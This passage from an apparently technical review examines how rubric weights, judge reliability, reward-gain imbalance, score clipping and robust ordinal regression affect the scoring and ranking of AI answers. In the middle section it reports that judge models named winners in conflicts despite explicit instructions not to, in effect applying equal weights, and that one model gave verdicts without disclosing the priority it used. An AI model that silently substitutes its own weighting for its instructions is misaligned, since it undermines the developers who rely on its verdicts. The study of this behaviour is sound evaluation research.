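If the experts split one formatting criterion into three, the other formatting criteria would lose weight but accuracy would keep its 19 percent. The shares can also be read as swings, so going from failing every formatting check to passing them all is worth half as much as doing the same for accuracy. The remedy is partial because splitting a criterion still shifts weight within its category, and someone has to choose the categories and their shares.

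Fixed shares also don't stop minor successes from making up for a major failure. The criterion for correct final results has the largest weight, 10.4 percent, so a workbook with wrong results can still score almost 90. An agent that returned the starting file unchanged would generally score around 50. Poeltl and colleagues therefore report a separate pass rate. To pass, a workbook must have correct final results and may fail at most one other criterion in the top level of importance, two in the next, three in the third and two in the lowest. The best of more than 20 agents passed 16 percent of the tasks.

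The small allowance for failures matters because the benchmark's judge makes mistakes. In a check against human experts, it wrongly failed 1.8 percent of the criteria that a workbook met. If a workbook had to pass all 109 criteria that this judge handles, and the judge's errors were independent, a perfect workbook would pass only about 14 percent of the time. Poeltl and colleagues calculate that, with the allowances, it passes 95 percent of the time.

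### The weight an item actually has

Even a well-chosen weight is only nominal, because the judge's scores also affect how much an item counts. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, study judges that give continuous scores, computed as the log-probability of answering "Yes" to an item minus the log-probability of "No". For each item k, they define the reward gain as the average score of answers that truly meet the item minus the average score of those that don't:

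Δₖ = E[score | met] − E[score | not met]

The item's influence on the expected reward is its weight times this gap, wₖΔₖ. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gaps on one dataset averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9, so equally weighted items often differed in influence by a factor of two or more.

Pass/fail verdicts have the same problem. Here the gap is the judge's pass rate on answers that meet the item minus its pass rate on answers that don't. Suppose the judge passes 80 percent of answers with an adequate referral and 40 percent of those without one, a gap of 0.4. For the item on plain words, the rates are 95 and 5 percent, a gap of 0.9. If the referral item has weight 4, its actual weight is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, while the plain words item, with weight 2, has an actual weight of 2 × 0.9 = 1.8.

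Fan and colleagues found that rescaling each item's scores to make every gap equal to 1 made the rankings worse, even though they had the true labels. They subtracted each item's average score for "not met" and divided by its gap. They counted a group of answers as correct only if the rewards put every pair in the right order, with answers that met more items ranked higher. The share of correct groups fell from 75.30 to 70.26 percent with Mistral-7B's raw scores, and from 36.99 to 21.95 percent with a stronger judge on a second dataset.

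The reason is that dividing by the gap also divides the judge's noise, so an item with a small gap ends up with more noise. The table gives an example with two items on which the judge's errors are normal and independent. The gap is 20 and the errors have a standard deviation of 5 on one item, while the gap is 2 and the standard deviation is 4 on the other. The table shows how often an answer that meets exactly one of the items gets a higher reward than an answer that meets neither.

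| The better answer meets | Raw scores | After equalising the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| only the item with the large gap | 99% | 64% |
| only the item with the small gap | 59% | 64% |

Equalising helps slightly with the item the judge can barely assess, but it ruins the comparison on the item the judge assesses well. In this example, the unequal gaps weight items by how reliably the judge can assess them, but not by importance, so a vital item that is hard to judge has little influence.

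Unequal gaps can also help or hurt, depending on which answer they favor. The raw scores were right for 99.0 percent of pairs in which the better answer met the items with larger gaps, and for 86.4 percent of pairs in which the worse answer did. Fan and colleagues' remedy limits only extreme scores. It sorts the scores in a group of answers into a low and a high cluster, takes the median of each, and moves any score outside the two medians to the nearer one, so no single item can contribute more than the distance between them. This clipping raised the share of correct groups from 75.3 to 77.2 percent with Mistral-7B and from 37.0 to 42.1 percent with the stronger judge on the second dataset. In GRPO training, a policy's average score on a writing benchmark rose from 43.3 to 52.2 with clipped scores and to 45.8 with raw ones.

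In a further test, the correct ranking came from official weights of 3 for hard requirements and 1 for soft ones. Across ten combinations of judge and scoring method, a sum using those same weights recovered the ranking better than equal weights in four, worse in four and equally well in two. Weights that a small network had learned from labelled examples did better than equal weights in nine. Most of the differences were small, but the results show that putting the right weights into a formula doesn't ensure that they have the intended effect.

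Group-relative training changes an item's influence again, because a pass/fail item that every sampled answer meets has no effect on the update. If a fraction p of the group passes an item with weight w, the item's weighted scores have a standard deviation of w√(p(1 − p)). In a group of eight, that is half the weight when four answers pass and about a third when only one does. With continuous scores, an item that every answer meets still affects the update, but not usefully, because the scores differ only in the judge's confidence.

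### When the rubric doesn't name a winner

A judge that compares whole answers, or gives each a single overall score, doesn't need explicit weights, but it still has to resolve conflicts between items. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces TradeoffBench, which tests what judges do when they aren't allowed to trade items off. Each test compares two answers on five pass/fail criteria, such as correctness, completeness and concision. In the main version, the judge sees only a list of which answer is ahead on each criterion, not the answers themselves. Under its instructions, an answer wins if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If each answer is ahead on something, the judge must reply that the comparison is undetermined. It may not use weights, priorities or majority votes.

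Six open-weight models, with their reasoning modes off, handled every case of dominance and equality correctly. But they named a winner in 9 to 81 percent of the 1,345 conflicts. Pan and colleagues then swapped the two answers' labels to find the choices that didn't depend on position. All 577 of these choices went to the answer that was ahead on more criteria, so the models had in effect applied equal weights, against explicit instructions. Many of the remaining choices changed with the order of the answers.

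Reasoning nearly eliminated the error in this artificial setting, with two violations in 9,720 judgments by three models. It helped less when the judge read real answers and had not been told how to handle conflicts. GPT-6.1-sol then named a winner in 176 of 400 conflicts, and in 119 of those it gave no indication of the priority it had used. The instructions allowed this, but a developer who reads only the verdict can't tell whether it follows from the rubric or from a weighting that the judge supplied.

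### Verdicts that every admissible weighting supports

*Ordinal regression revisited* (Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński, 2008) presents a method, known as robust ordinal regression, that asks people to compare whole alternatives because they find this easier than stating weights. The decision maker compares a few familiar alternatives, and the method then considers every additive model that agrees with those comparisons, instead of picking one. Alternative *a* is necessarily at least as good as *b* if all these models rank it so, and possibly at least as good if at least one does. Before the decision maker has compared anything, only dominance yields necessary preferences. Each informative comparison rules out some models, so more preferences become necessary and fewer remain merely possible.

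Pan and colleagues apply it to rubrics. With pass/fail items an additive model is just a set of weights, so they compute the smallest and largest lead that one answer can have over another under any admissible set. They accept a winner only if both figures have the same sign. Their example is a question about how to get to campus, with these two answers:

| | Answer A | Answer B | First weighting | Second weighting |
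|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | pass | fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | pass | fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | fail | pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | fail | pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under the first weighting, and B wins by the same margin under the second. Both weightings are consistent with the rubric, so A's lead can be anywhere from +0.40 to −0.40, and the rubric does not support naming either one the winner.

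For the feverish baby, suppose the developer says only that no item matters more than the referral. A's lead over B is the referral's weight minus the combined weight of the three items that only B passes. The lead is +1 if the referral has all the weight, but −0.5 if the referral and those three items share it equally, so either answer could still win. Suppose the developer then compares two imaginary answers and prefers one that contains only the referral to one that contains everything else. Every admissible weighting must now give the referral more than half the total weight. A therefore beats B, and the answer with the referral wins every other comparison in which only one answer has it. This single comparison of whole answers sets a priority that ICW can express only if α is large enough.

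Training still needs one score for each answer, which the developer can compute with any weighting from the admissible set. Every weighting in the set gives the same result for the settled comparisons. The other comparisons depend on the arbitrary choice of weighting, but the developer knows which ones they are and can ask more questions about them.

Pan and colleagues tested the approach on people's own ratings. In 30,425 comparisons of AI models on four criteria, dominance alone settled 78.0 percent. Restricting every weight to between 0.20 and 0.40 raised that to 80.5 percent. The added verdicts disagreed with the rater's overall choice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.9 percent for the verdicts from dominance. In another dataset, they derived admissible weights for each of 80 raters from at most four of the rater's earlier choices. No set of weights fit the choices of two raters.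 For the other raters, the weights settled an extra 2.3 percent of comparisons, but 15 percent of the new verdicts contradicted the rater.

It mattered far more whose scores the rule used. For 2,707 comparisons in the second dataset, Pan and colleagues applied the dominance rule first to a rater's own scores on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, then to the average scores of three other people who judged the same answers. Disagreement with the rater's overall choice rose from 0.6 to 28.8 percent. The rule used no weights in either case, so better weights could not have closed the gap.
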